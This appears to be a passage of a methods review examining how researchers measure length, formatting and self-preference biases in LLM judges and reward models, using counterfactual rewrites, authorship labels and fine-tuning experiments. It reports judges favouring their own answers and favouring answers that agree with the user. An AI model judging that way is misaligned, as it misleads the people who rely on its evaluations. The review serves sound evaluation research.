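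These before-and-after comparisons are rough, because the two versions used different numbers of examples. Qwen2.5-32B on MATH500, for instance, had 24 examples without reasoning and 102 with it. Some of the change may come from the examples rather than the reasoning.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* also tested chain-of-thought on its pairs of answers with nearly equal scores. Four judges with a strong preference for their own answers explained their reasoning before giving a verdict, and in some cases their bias increased slightly. Reasoning has less chance to help by exposing a mistake in these pairs, since neither answer is supposed to be worse.

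## Editing only the length or style of an answer

Matched answers by different models may still differ in quality. A researcher can get a closer match by rewriting one answer so that only its length or style changes, which is called a counterfactual edit. If the edit changes nothing else, a judge that prefers one version must be responding to the length or style.

### Padding and truncation

In the padding test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 rephrased the numbered lists in 23 MT-Bench answers, and the researchers put each rephrased list in front of the original, so a five-item list became a ten-item list that made every point twice. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%).

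This is strong evidence of length bias in Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, because repeating a list is very unlikely to have improved 21 of 23 answers. GPT-4's result is harder to interpret. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about 1% to 28%. Zheng and colleagues also count a tie as a pass, so a judge with length bias can pass the test. If repetition makes an answer worse by 1 on the logistic scale and the judge has a length bias of 1, the two cancel out and the judge may declare a tie.

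Soumik, in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies*, edited answers in two opposite ways. For the expansion test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote longer versions of 50 short answers, elaborating on them without adding facts. The longer versions averaged 178 words, compared with 64 for the originals. For the truncation test, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, so the longer version was clearly more complete.

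The expansion score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. Truncation accuracy is how often the judge chose the complete answer.

| Judge | Expansion score | Truncation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.96 |
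| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 1.00 |

Both tests are needed to tell length bias from a judgment of quality. A judge that always picked the shorter answer would score below zero on the expansions, as would one that penalized filler, but only the one that penalized filler would pass the truncation test. Like a judge that favored complete answers, a judge that always picked the longer answer would pass the truncation test, but it would score +1.00 on the expansions.

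The truncation results are most useful for Claude and GPT-4o, because they show that these judges don't simply avoid long answers. They are less informative about the other three judges, which would do well on truncation whether they favored length or completeness. The expansion scores of these three, which are well below +1.00, are better evidence that they don't judge by length alone.

The smaller expansion scores are uncertain. Claude's −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer in only six more pairs than the longer one, a difference that could be due to chance. Its score rose to +0.06 when the prompt required step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-4o's rose to +0.26.

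In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so the longer answer in them is the original, without the added elaboration. Even if Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the longer answer in all 16, they must still have favoured it in the other 34. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score could come entirely from the 16 pairs.

The longer answer came first in 34 pairs and second in 16, so a judge that always picked the first answer would score +0.36. Soumik tested for position bias using identical answers, but this test can miss it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias in the audit by Norman and colleagues, so position can explain very little of its score. If Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the first answer here as strongly as it favoured one position in that audit, position would account for about 0.09 of its 0.24 score.

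### How an unbiased judge should respond to padding

In Soumik's dataset, the expected verdict is a tie on the expansion pairs, where one answer is a padded version of the other, and a score of zero counts as unbiased. But padding makes an answer worse for most readers, because they have to read more to learn the same thing. An unbiased judge should therefore prefer the shorter answer, so a tie is a sign of some length bias.

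*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of padding. A user says that a model's accuracy was 68% before an update and should be around 70% afterwards, with results varying by about 2 points between runs, and asks what performance to expect. The short answer gives a figure of around 70%. The padded answer adds a sentence beginning "In other words" that repeats this figure, so a judge should rate the short answer higher.

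Now suppose the expansion instead adds that a single result of 68% or 72% would be normal because of the variation between runs. A rule against new facts might allow this addition, since it follows from the question and the original answer. But the longer answer should win in this case, because the addition helps the user, who might otherwise see a 68% result and think the update had failed.

Instructions for padding an answer often allow additions that improve it as well as additions that only make it longer. The prompt in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) forbids new facts, arguments and conclusions, but it permits redundant phrasing, examples that restate a point and elaborations of existing claims. A well-chosen example can make an answer much easier to understand without adding a claim.

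We therefore can't treat Soumik's scores as measures of bias until someone has judged which version in each pair is better. If the shorter version is better in 70% of pairs and the longer one in 30%, a perfect judge would score −0.40, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's +0.40 would show a large length bias. If those shares are reversed, a perfect judge would score +0.40, the same as Gemini.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* avoids this problem by using pairs from JudgeBench, where one answer is known to be right and the other wrong, and making only the wrong answer about 50% longer. The judge should still prefer the right answer, whether the padding is tedious or harmless. A fall in the judge's accuracy is therefore evidence of length bias, unless the added text made the wrong answer more convincing in some other way.

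The fall in accuracy when the wrong answer is padded is likely to understate the judge's bias towards longer answers. Suppose the correct answer is better by 1 on the logistic scale, so that the judge picks it 73% of the time when the lengths are equal. If padding makes the wrong answer worse by 0.3, an unbiased judge's accuracy would rise to 79%. A judge with a bias of 0.5 towards the longer answer would be right 69% of the time. The observed fall would be 4 points, although the bias lowers accuracy by 10 points compared with an unbiased judge.

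### Why one rewrite is not enough

Padding tests assume that the rewriting model changes only what it is asked to change, but language models often change other features too, for example by correcting typos or making the tone more formal. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) developed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) to remove some of these side effects.

The method was applied to reward models, which developers train to give answers numerical scores. Those scores can then guide the training of another model. The method also works for judges that compare two answers.

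The simplest way to measure how length affects a reward model's scores is to subtract the average score of short answers from the average score of long ones. Reber and colleagues call this the naive method. The difference may not come from length alone, because long answers may also be better in other ways.

Comparing each answer with a single rewrite of it works better, but only the rewrite has gone through the rewriting model. If that model also corrects typos, the rewrite gains points for spelling, regardless of how its length changes.

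RATE rewrites the answer a second time to reverse the first change, then compares the two rewritten versions. Rewriting corrects the typos in both, so the corrections don't affect the comparison.

In one example, the researchers tested whether starting a film review with a vowel affected a reward model's score, which it shouldn't. The original review, which began with a vowel and was full of typos, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite made the review begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6.

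Beginning with a vowel has no effect on the score, as comparing the two rewrites shows, but comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that it lowers the score by 2 points.

### The estimator and its assumptions

Let R be the reward model's score, and let long(y) and short(y) be rewrites that make the answer y longer or shorter. For an answer that was long to begin with, RATE estimates the effect of length as

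R(long(short(y))) − R(short(y)).

For an answer that was short to begin with, the estimate is

R(long(y)) − R(short(long(y))).

Both subtract the score of a short rewrite from the score of a long one. The overall estimate is the average of these differences over all the answers in the dataset.

To see why the side effects cancel, split each score into two parts. Let a₁ and a₀ be the parts that depend on the answer being long or short, together with anything that rewriting never changes, such as the topic. Let s be the part that depends on features that rewriting may disturb, such as spelling. Its value is s₀ in the original, s₁ after one rewrite and s₂ after two. For an answer that was originally long:

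1. The original scores a₁ + s₀.
2. The short rewrite scores a₀ + s₁.
3. The long rewrite of that rewrite scores a₁ + s₂.
4. A single-rewrite comparison subtracts line 2 from line 1 and gives (a₁ − a₀) + (s₀ − s₁). The last bracket is an error, and it does not shrink with more data.
5. RATE subtracts line 2 from line 3 and gives (a₁ − a₀) + (s₂ − s₁). If s₁ and s₂ are equal on average, the last bracket averages zero.

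Reber and colleagues make two assumptions in this proof. The first is that side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o is as likely to fix a typo when it shortens an answer as when it lengthens one. The second is that effects on the score are additive, so correcting a typo adds the same amount to a long answer as to a short one. They prove that under these assumptions the estimate is right on average and its error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. They present the assumptions as sufficient for the method to work and don't claim that they always hold.

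The first assumption also implies that the side effects of a second rewrite replace those of the first, which is false if the second rewrite polishes the text further. Suppose each rewrite adds p to the score by improving the prose. For originally long answers, the long version has been rewritten twice and the short version once, so the estimate is too high by p. For originally short answers, it is too low by p. These errors cancel in the overall average if the dataset has equal numbers of originally long and short answers.

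Reber and colleagues also report separate estimates for the two groups, which can differ substantially. They suggest that a reward model's preferences may be asymmetric, but accumulated polish could also produce such a difference.

### Tests where the right answer is known

In the main test, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. They varied the share of misspelled words and scored the reviews with the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM. The true effect of beginning with a vowel should stay near zero regardless of the number of typos. As the typos increased, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more and more negative, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

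Another test measured how a review's length affects a sentiment classifier, a small model that predicts whether the review is positive. Longer reviews should not be more positive, so the true effect is again about zero. The researchers resampled around 9,000 film reviews to gradually strengthen the correlation between length and positive sentiment, until every long review was positive and every short one negative. As the correlation grew, the naive estimate rose steeply. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed near zero, though the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards and RATE's did not.

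These are convincing tests of whether RATE removes side effects like typo correction. They don't test what happens if lengthening an answer adds useful content, because a sentiment classifier isn't designed to reward it.

### Apparent length bias in reward models

Reber and colleagues then compared RATE with the naive method on several leading reward models. The naive method gave much larger estimates of the effect of length. They conclude that the "length bias" of reward models may come mainly from naive evaluation. The longer answers in the data were apparently better in other ways, or at least had other features that the models rewarded.

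The company NCSOFT trained a reward model to correct several supposed biases of FsfairX, including its preference for length. RATE suggests that the improvement on length is smaller than it first appears, and that the new model may have started to penalize complexity.

The researchers' published samples show how much a single rewrite can exaggerate the effect. Eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations from an online forum, come with scores from the reward model ArmoRM. Averaged over the eight, being longer is worth 0.019 points with a single rewrite and 0.002 with RATE. Four of the answers were originally short, and lengthening them raised their scores by 0.029 on average. Shortening them again lowered the scores by only 0.004. Most of the gain must therefore have come from changes that survived the second rewrite, such as better formatting. (Eight answers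 are too few to estimate ArmoRM's overall response to length.)

### When lengthening adds content

RATE cannot remove a side effect that depends on the direction of the rewrite. Lengthening an answer tends to add content and shortening it tends to remove content, so the longer of the two rewritten versions will usually have more content.

Suppose a reward model has no length bias and adds 0.01 to an answer's score for each useful point. If the long rewrites contain five more useful points than the short ones, RATE will estimate a length effect of 0.05. Rewriting the answer a second time doesn't correct this error, because the extra points appear whenever the answer becomes longer and disappear whenever it becomes shorter.

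The samples suggest that GPT-4o changes content even when the prompt tells it to change only the length. One original answer lists "Smaller form factors available" as an advantage of solid-state drives. The long rewrite explains that the drives come in a variety of sizes. When GPT-4o shortens that rewrite, the result still mentions that the drives suit compact devices, which the original item did not. Added content that remains after shortening cancels out when the two rewrites are compared, but added content that GPT-4o drops does not.

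RATE estimates the effect of asking GPT-4o for a longer answer instead of a shorter one, including the effect of any content the rewrite adds or removes. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the instruction determines which attribute the rewrite changes.

A RATE estimate near zero therefore doesn't show that a reward model is unbiased, just as the near-zero correlations that Norman and colleagues found didn't show that judges were unbiased. Testing for bias also requires finding out which version of the answer is better.

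### Asking people about the same pairs

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) combined RATE's double rewrites with human verdicts. They edited answers to increase one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. For each feature, people compared 100 pairs of rewritten answers, with three votes per pair. The researchers then tested four reward models and three judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) on edited answers.

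This design still works if an edit changes the quality of an answer, because the people and the models compare the same two texts. The sample edit for length, for example, adds several facts. The original answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the hormone cortisol. A model that prefers such a version is choosing a text that is both longer and more detailed.

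The models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time and the version with a list 89.5% of the time. The preference for lists was stronger, but people liked lists as well, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority less often about lists than about any other feature. Judges and people differed most clearly on agreement with the user. The judges preferred the answer that agreed more with the user about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about 50% of the time.

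The scoring may make the models look more biased than they are. People could call a pair a tie, and Bharadwaj and colleagues count a tie as not preferring the edited version. A reward model, however, almost always scores one version higher. If people call 20% of pairs ties and split the rest evenly, they will prefer the edited version 40% of the time. A reward model that favors neither version overall will score the edited one higher 50% of the time, so the scoring alone creates a gap of 10 percentage points.

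In the headline result, models went against the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, but this includes ordinary disagreement about close pairs. If people and a model each preferred the longer version 60% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, they would disagree on 48% of pairs even though neither favoured length more than the other. The difference between how often models and people choose the edited version is a better measure of bias than how often they disagree.

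### Edits to style

Formatting seems easier to edit than length, because the same content can appear as a list or as a paragraph. Soumik tested 50 answers, each in a markdown version and a plain prose version, and showed the judges each pair in both orders. On the same scale as the expansion score, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

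Even with the content fixed, formatting can affect quality. Claude always preferred markdown on maths and factual questions but had no preference on creative writing. GPT-4o preferred prose for creative writing, with a score of −0.45. Steps and headings probably make a calculation easier to follow, but they would spoil most stories. Soumik accepts that judges may be responding to a real gain in readability on technical questions. However, his small human study found a weaker preference for markdown than most of the judges had, and its two participants agreed on only 53% of pairs.

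Many style edits change more than style. *VoirDire* (2026) reuses a popular set of GPT-4 rewrites of answers to 142 questions. The rewrites add either emoji and formatting or references, but *VoirDire* notes that they can also rephrase or expand the answer. A judge that scores the rewrite higher may then be responding to the added text rather than the style.

*BiasScope* (2026) tells the rewriting model to keep an answer's final conclusion word for word and, in most cases, to keep its length about the same, but lets it freely edit the reasoning. Keeping the conclusion means the rewrite can't change whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct. But it could make the explanation clearer or introduce a mistake, and a good judge should notice either.

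*Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of language models as reviewers of research papers, uses stricter rules. It creates two versions of each paper that differ in one respect, such as how confident the writing sounds, and requires both to keep the original's content, length and structure. Since both versions are rewrites, side effects that they share cancel out, much as in RATE. The direction of the edit may still matter, because making a cautious claim sound certain can turn a true statement into a false one.

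### Checking the edits

Reber and colleagues checked their edits mainly by reading them, and they say that judging an edit's quality is ultimately subjective. They found that when an answer was phrased as a question, GPT-4o sometimes answered it instead of rewriting it, and they changed the instructions to deal with this. When asked to give a neutral question about folding clothes a negative tone, GPT-4o produced the phrase "annoyingly the same size". The researchers avoided datasets where failures like this were common.

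RewardExplainer, by He and colleagues, is a more systematic attempt. It trains a language model to suggest which features of an answer made a reward model prefer it, then tests each suggestion with two edits. Adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower its score. A suggestion passes only if both scores move as predicted. For the reward model FsfairX, 48.4% of the suggestions from the best version of the explainer passed, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's. If the scores moved up or down at random, about 25% would pass.

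Testing both the addition and the removal of a feature gives some protection against side effects of rewriting. If rewriting always raises an answer's score, adding the feature will seem to help even when the reward model ignores it. But removing the feature will raise the score too, so the suggestion that the model favors the feature will fail the test. Testing both edits gives no protection when adding the feature improves the answer and removing it makes the answer worse.

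He and colleagues kept the edits small by first having a language model find the words in each answer that showed the feature, then editing only around those words where possible. They checked the results on 50 pairs of answers. Two models rated each edit from 1 to 10 on whether it made the intended change and left the rest of the answer alone.

| Method | Rated by GPT-5-mini: adding | Rated by GPT-5-mini: removing | Rated by GPT-4.1-mini: adding | Rated by GPT-4.1-mini: removing |
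|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided by the relevant words | 9.60 | 9.32 | 9.49 | 9.19 |
| Direct instruction | 9.38 | 7.97 | 9.44 | 8.43 |
| Random edit | 3.17 | 1.82 | 3.33 | 4.21 |

Removing a feature cleanly is evidently harder than adding one, and pointing the editor to the relevant words helps most with removal. But GPT-5-mini rated edits it had written itself. The other rater was a model from the same company, and no people rated the edits.

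The ratings also measure whether an edit was small, not whether it left the answer equally good. In one example, a user asks why cattle can fly. The original answer says confusingly that cattle "have wings or the ability to fly" but aren't naturally capable of flight. To make the answer more direct, the editor added an opening sentence saying that cattle cannot fly. The reward model's score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The edit is small and follows the instruction, but it makes the answer much better, so the higher score is not a sign of bias.

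*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) checks quality more directly. Six computer science students compared edited answers with the originals, in 250 pairs where the edit changed length and 250 where it changed emotional tone. Three students rated each pair on a five-point scale, where 1 means the edited answer is much worse, 3 equivalent and 5 much better. They rated four things, including whether the edit preserved the original's factual claims.

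The study's stated aim is to confirm that the edits did not make answers worse, and it reports the share of ratings of 1 or 2. For a test of length bias, the number of edits that made an answer better is just as important. An average rating near 3 doesn't show this number, because improvements to some answers can offset damage to others. With the ratings for each pair, a researcher could keep only the pairs that readers found equivalent, or compare the judge's choice with the readers' choice on every pair.

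## Changing who wrote the answer, or who the judge thinks wrote it

A judge can identify who wrote an answer from a label in the prompt, or possibly from the text itself. Researchers can therefore change the label, rewrite the text to hide its author, or change how well the judge recognizes its own writing, but these experiments estimate different things.

| What the researcher changes | What stays the same | What a change in the verdicts measures |
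|---|---|---|
| The stated author | The text and the judge | The judge's reaction to the label |
| The style of the text | The judge and, ideally, the answer's quality | The judge's reaction to everything the rewrite changed |
| The judge's ability to recognize its own text | The text | The effect of everything that changed inside the judge |

Changing the label that names an answer's author is the closest equivalent to swapping the order of two answers. The text stays the same, so an unbiased judge should give it the same mark under either label, however good it is. But most studies of self-preference don't tell the judge who wrote each answer, and a judge's reaction to a label may reveal little about how it marks unlabeled answers.

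### Labels on selections that have no writing style

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, read 200 one-sentence story constraints describing events, characters, settings and styles. Each model picked 20 as the most useful for writing a single story, and did this 30 times. No model wrote a story, so all the wording came from the shared pool. The selections still differed enough between models that a simple classifier could tell which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

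The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, including originality and coherence, without knowing who had made them. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections 1.09 points more than other models' selections, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave its own 0.90 points less. Part of Kimi's gap reflected quality, since nearly every judge rated its selections highly. The estimated average self-preference was 0.18 points after controlling for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge. The estimate fell to 0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave most selections one of two adjacent scores.

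Leaving these two out is reasonable, because a judge that gives everything about the same mark will seem to overrate its own selections if the other judges rate them low. But the finding that self-preference vanished depends on excluding them. When the researchers kept all ten judges and allowed self-preference to differ between them, the average was still 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.44. The blind scores are therefore compatible with either no average self-preference or a considerable one. The small effect in the opposite direction appeared only for originality, and it was not statistically significant in this analysis either.

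In the label experiment, the researchers gave each judge 40 pairs of selections. Each pair contained one selection by the judge and one by another model, which the judge had scored almost equally in a blind test. The judge then scored each selection separately, once with the label "your own selection" and once with a label attributing it to "another language model". One of the two labels was always false, and neither named a model.

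The judge scored selections 0.43 points higher when they were labeled "own" than when they were labeled "other". The label had about the same effect whether it was true or false. The selection's true source made a difference of only 0.02 points, but this isn't evidence about self-preference, because the researchers had matched the pairs on the judge's blind scores.

| Judge | Change under "own" label | Change under "other" label | Difference between labels |
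|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

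The last column is the most reliable because only the label differs between the two scores. The other columns compare a labelled score with the blind score, and the labelled prompt also had a new opening sentence, which could explain some of the change. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, gave lower scores under both labels than in the blind test.

The labels affected Qwen3.6-35B-A3B more than any other judge, yet it had scored its own selections well below other models' when judging without labels. So a judge that is strongly affected by labels doesn't necessarily favor its own work when there are none.

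### What the story task leaves out

A judge that isn't told who wrote an answer can favor its own only through cues in the text, and style is one of the most likely cues. The story task removes style, so finding little self-preference there doesn't show that judges are fair to ordinary answers, where style is present. The researchers argue that familiarity should still have produced self-preference, since each model's selections followed a recognizable pattern. But they concede that the pattern may have been too weak for a judge to notice in a single selection.

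Choosing 20 sentences from a list is also very different from answering a question. The task has no correct selection, and a label may matter less when a judge can check whether an answer is right. The researchers did not check their scoring criteria against human ratings.

The researchers repeated the label experiment with a more realistic task. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote them all in a common style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, or about 2% of the range, compared with 7% in the story task. It raised novelty scores by 0.24 points but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12, so the label's effect depends on the criterion. Judges may treat their own ideas, or language models' ideas in general, as bold but hard to carry out.

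### Naming the models

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* reports a small effect in the other direction. The eight judges ranked the answers to 200 medical questions twice, with and without the names of the models that wrote them. Without names, a judge ranked its own answer 1.24 places higher than the other judges did. With names, the difference was 1.15 places. The fall of 0.09 was statistically significant overall, but after correction for multiple tests it was significant for only one individual judge, Claude Opus 5.

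The two studies don't contradict each other, because they labeled the work differently. The label "your own selection" directly marks the work as the judge's own, while "GPT-5.6 Sol" does so only if the judge can identify itself as GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model's name also carries its reputation. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* describes an earlier experiment by Saraf and colleagues (2025) in which the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them. Claude therefore seemed biased towards itself and Gemini against itself, but both may have been reacting to the names as any other judge would.

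The medical study showed the names to every judge, including the outside judges whose rankings serve as the baseline. Opus had already ranked its own answers first almost every time, so showing the names could hardly raise them further. If the outside judges ranked Opus's answers slightly higher after seeing the names, Opus's measured bias would fall even if its own rankings stayed the same.

Swapping the names between two answers avoids this problem because it needs no outside judges. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) did this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, using news summaries from the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail datasets. The table gives each judge's average confidence that its own summary was better.

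| Dataset | Judge | Correct names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | GPT-4 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| XSUM | GPT-3.5 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| XSUM | Llama 2 7B | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| CNN | GPT-4 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| CNN | GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| CNN | Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On XSUM, GPT-4's preference depended mostly on the names attached to the summaries, but on CNN, swapping the names hardly changed it. Even without names, GPT-4 preferred its own summaries much more strongly on CNN (0.91, compared with 0.71 on XSUM), so a label was less likely to change its choice.

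Most of the preference in the medical result was there without any names, so blind judging will not remove it.

### Rewriting both answers in one style

If judges favour their own style, giving all the answers the same style should reduce self-preference. Chen and colleagues tested this in their work on the DBG score, which is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate a panel gives them. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers to be "attractive" or "humorous", and removed it from the panel.

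| Judge | Style | DBG score before | DBG score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | attractive | 18.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | attractive | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | humorous | 8.4% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | humorous | 2.0% | 1.2% |

These falls don't show how much of the original preference was a bias towards style, because a rewriter can change quality too. DeepSeek-V3 is much stronger than Llama-3.1-8B, and may have fixed mistakes or confusing sentences while making an answer more attractive. In the logistic model of quality plus bias, suppose a judge picks its own answers 73% of the time before rewriting and 60% afterwards. The sum of quality gap and bias then falls from 1 to 0.4. The 0.6 drop could reflect a bias towards the judge's own style, or a real quality advantage that the judge's answers had until the rewriter gave it to the other answers as well.

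Subtracting the panel's verdict doesn't fully solve this, because random mistakes raise the DBG score of the weaker model in a pair, here Llama-3.1-8B. A judge that picked winners at random would choose its own answers 50% of the time. If Llama did this, and the panel preferred Llama's answers 31% of the time before rewriting and 43% afterwards, its DBG score would fall from 19 to 7 points without any self-preference.

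If the judge is biased, making the answers closer in quality can have the opposite effect, because the same bias then changes more verdicts. The fall in the DBG score could therefore be larger or smaller than the fall in bias.

Chen and colleagues checked that rewriting had preserved the meaning by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The embeddings of the originals and the rewrites largely overlapped. But correcting a wrong date would improve an answer and hardly change its embedding. They also ran the check on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which probably needed fewer corrections than those by Llama-3.1-8B.

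### Changing two words

A smaller edit leaves less room for a change in quality. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, changed just two words. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. Each model then judged pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. The pairs of interest were those in which the judge had written the wrong answer.

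Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, replaced two words in each judge's explanation with synonyms. The judges became less able to recognize their own answers and more likely to choose the competing model's correct answer.

The synonyms might have made the explanations slightly worse, which would be a fair reason to prefer them less. To test this, Mahbub and Feng compared how much the edits changed a judge's preferences when one of the answers was its own and when two other models had written both. All five judges changed their preferences more when their own answer was involved. A loss of quality should have affected both cases about equally, so this is good evidence that the edits affected self-evaluation specifically. Human raters also judged the original and edited versions equivalent on 500 examples.

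The comparison assumes that the judges were as close to changing their verdicts on their own answers as on other models' answers. If a judge was less confident in its verdicts on its own answers, the same edit would affect those verdicts more.

The smaller judges may also have had little bias to remove. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* tests for bias by substituting other models' wrong answers. On these questions, Llama-4-Scout favoured its own wrong answers 6 to 8 percentage points more than those of other models, while Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B favoured their own less.

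Mahbub and Feng also tried the edit on short programs, changing the coding style but requiring the new version to give the same results on every test case. The judges again recognized their own code less often, and they rejected it more often when it was faulty. Since the test results matched, the edit probably didn't fix or add a bug, but it could have made the code harder to read.

### Why paraphrasing made self-preference worse

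In the next experiment, each judge paraphrased the other model's answer so that both answers would be in the judge's own style. The judges became better at picking out their own answers and more likely to prefer their own wrong ones, although Mahbub and Feng had expected self-preference to fall again.

They conclude that judges recognize and favour answers at more than one level. Even without differences in style, a judge can still choose the answer it agrees with. On a multiple-choice question, a judge that thinks the answer is B can easily guess that it wrote the answer that says B.

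This also weakens one of their earlier results. When the judge's own answer was wrong, recognition and preference had a correlation of 0.63, which they take as evidence that recognition leads to preference. But if a model judges B to be correct, that could lead it both to prefer the answer that says B and to claim that answer as its own. The correlation could then arise even if recognizing an answer had no effect on the verdict.

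Paraphrasing could also have damaged the other model's answer. The judge had chosen a different option itself, so it may have weakened the argument for this one when rewording it. Mahbub and Feng's comparison with other models' answers would help here too, but they used it to check the synonyms.

Mahbub and Feng also swapped the explanations, so that the judge's wrong option came with the other model's explanation and the correct option came with one by the judge. The three larger judges chose the correct option more often after the swap. Mahbub and Feng see this as a sign that strong models favour their own writing even when it contradicts their original choice. But a larger model's explanation may just be more convincing.

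### Training a judge to recognize itself

The idea that recognition drives self-preference goes back mainly to Panickssery and colleagues, who tested it by changing the judge instead of the text. They used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, and asked each model two separate questions about a pair of news summaries: which one it had written, and which one it preferred. GPT-4 was the best at recognizing its own summaries and also preferred them most. (The scores pool comparisons with the other two models and with the summaries that came with the articles.)

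Three models are too few to establish a relationship, so the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, using up to 500 articles. They then tested the models on 500 other articles. As controls, they trained other versions to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels, or the more readable one. The table shows GPT-3.5's results after training and testing on CNN/DailyMail. A score of 0.5 means no recognition or no preference.

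| What GPT-3.5 learned to pick | Recognition score | Self-preference score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no fine-tuning) | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Its own summary | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| The more readable summary | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| The longer summary | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| The summary with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Across the fine-tuned models, self-preference rose almost linearly with recognition. The controls fell on the same line, which Panickssery and colleagues take as support for their hypothesis.

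The controls suggest another explanation. A recognition score of 0.18 implies that a model is confidently wrong about which summary it wrote, and learning to count vowels shouldn't cause that. The prompts for training, recognition and preference all had the same form: an article, two summaries, and an instruction to answer "1" or "2". A model that has learned to pick the summary with more vowels may keep doing so whatever the question. Its recognition and preference scores would then match because it gives the same answer to both questions. Likewise, training a model to pick its own summary would raise both scores.

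On XSUM, the correlation between GPT-3.5's two answers on individual pairs rose from 0.41 to 0.74 after training on 500 articles from that dataset. The rise would be expected if training made the model treat the two questions alike, but a real effect of recognition could also produce it.

Panickssery and colleagues ruled out one alternative explanation, that training improved the models' summaries and so gave the models a good reason to prefer their own. On average, judges slightly preferred the summaries written before training. The researchers say their experiments don't prove that recognition causes self-preference. They also note that a model may recognize its own writing by a feature like length, which would make that feature part of the mechanism and not a confounder. Their correlation can't distinguish between these possibilities.

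They also had no measure of the summaries' true quality. They argue that some of the preference must be unjustified because, when two models judge each other, their self-preference scores add up to more than 1. If model A's summaries are better than model B's 60% of the time, B's are better 40% of the time, so two perfect judges' scores would add up to exactly 1. But a poor judge can raise the total without favouring itself. If A correctly picks its own summaries 80% of the time, and B chooses at random and so picks its own 50% of the time, the total is 1.3.

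### Steering the judge's internal activations

*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) changed the judge's activations, the long lists of numbers a language model computes as it processes a prompt. The researchers recorded the activations when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave biased verdicts and when it gave unbiased ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a steering vector, which they could add to the activations while the judge was running to push it away from self-preference. They made a second kind of vector by optimization, adjusting its numbers until the judge chose the answer they wanted.

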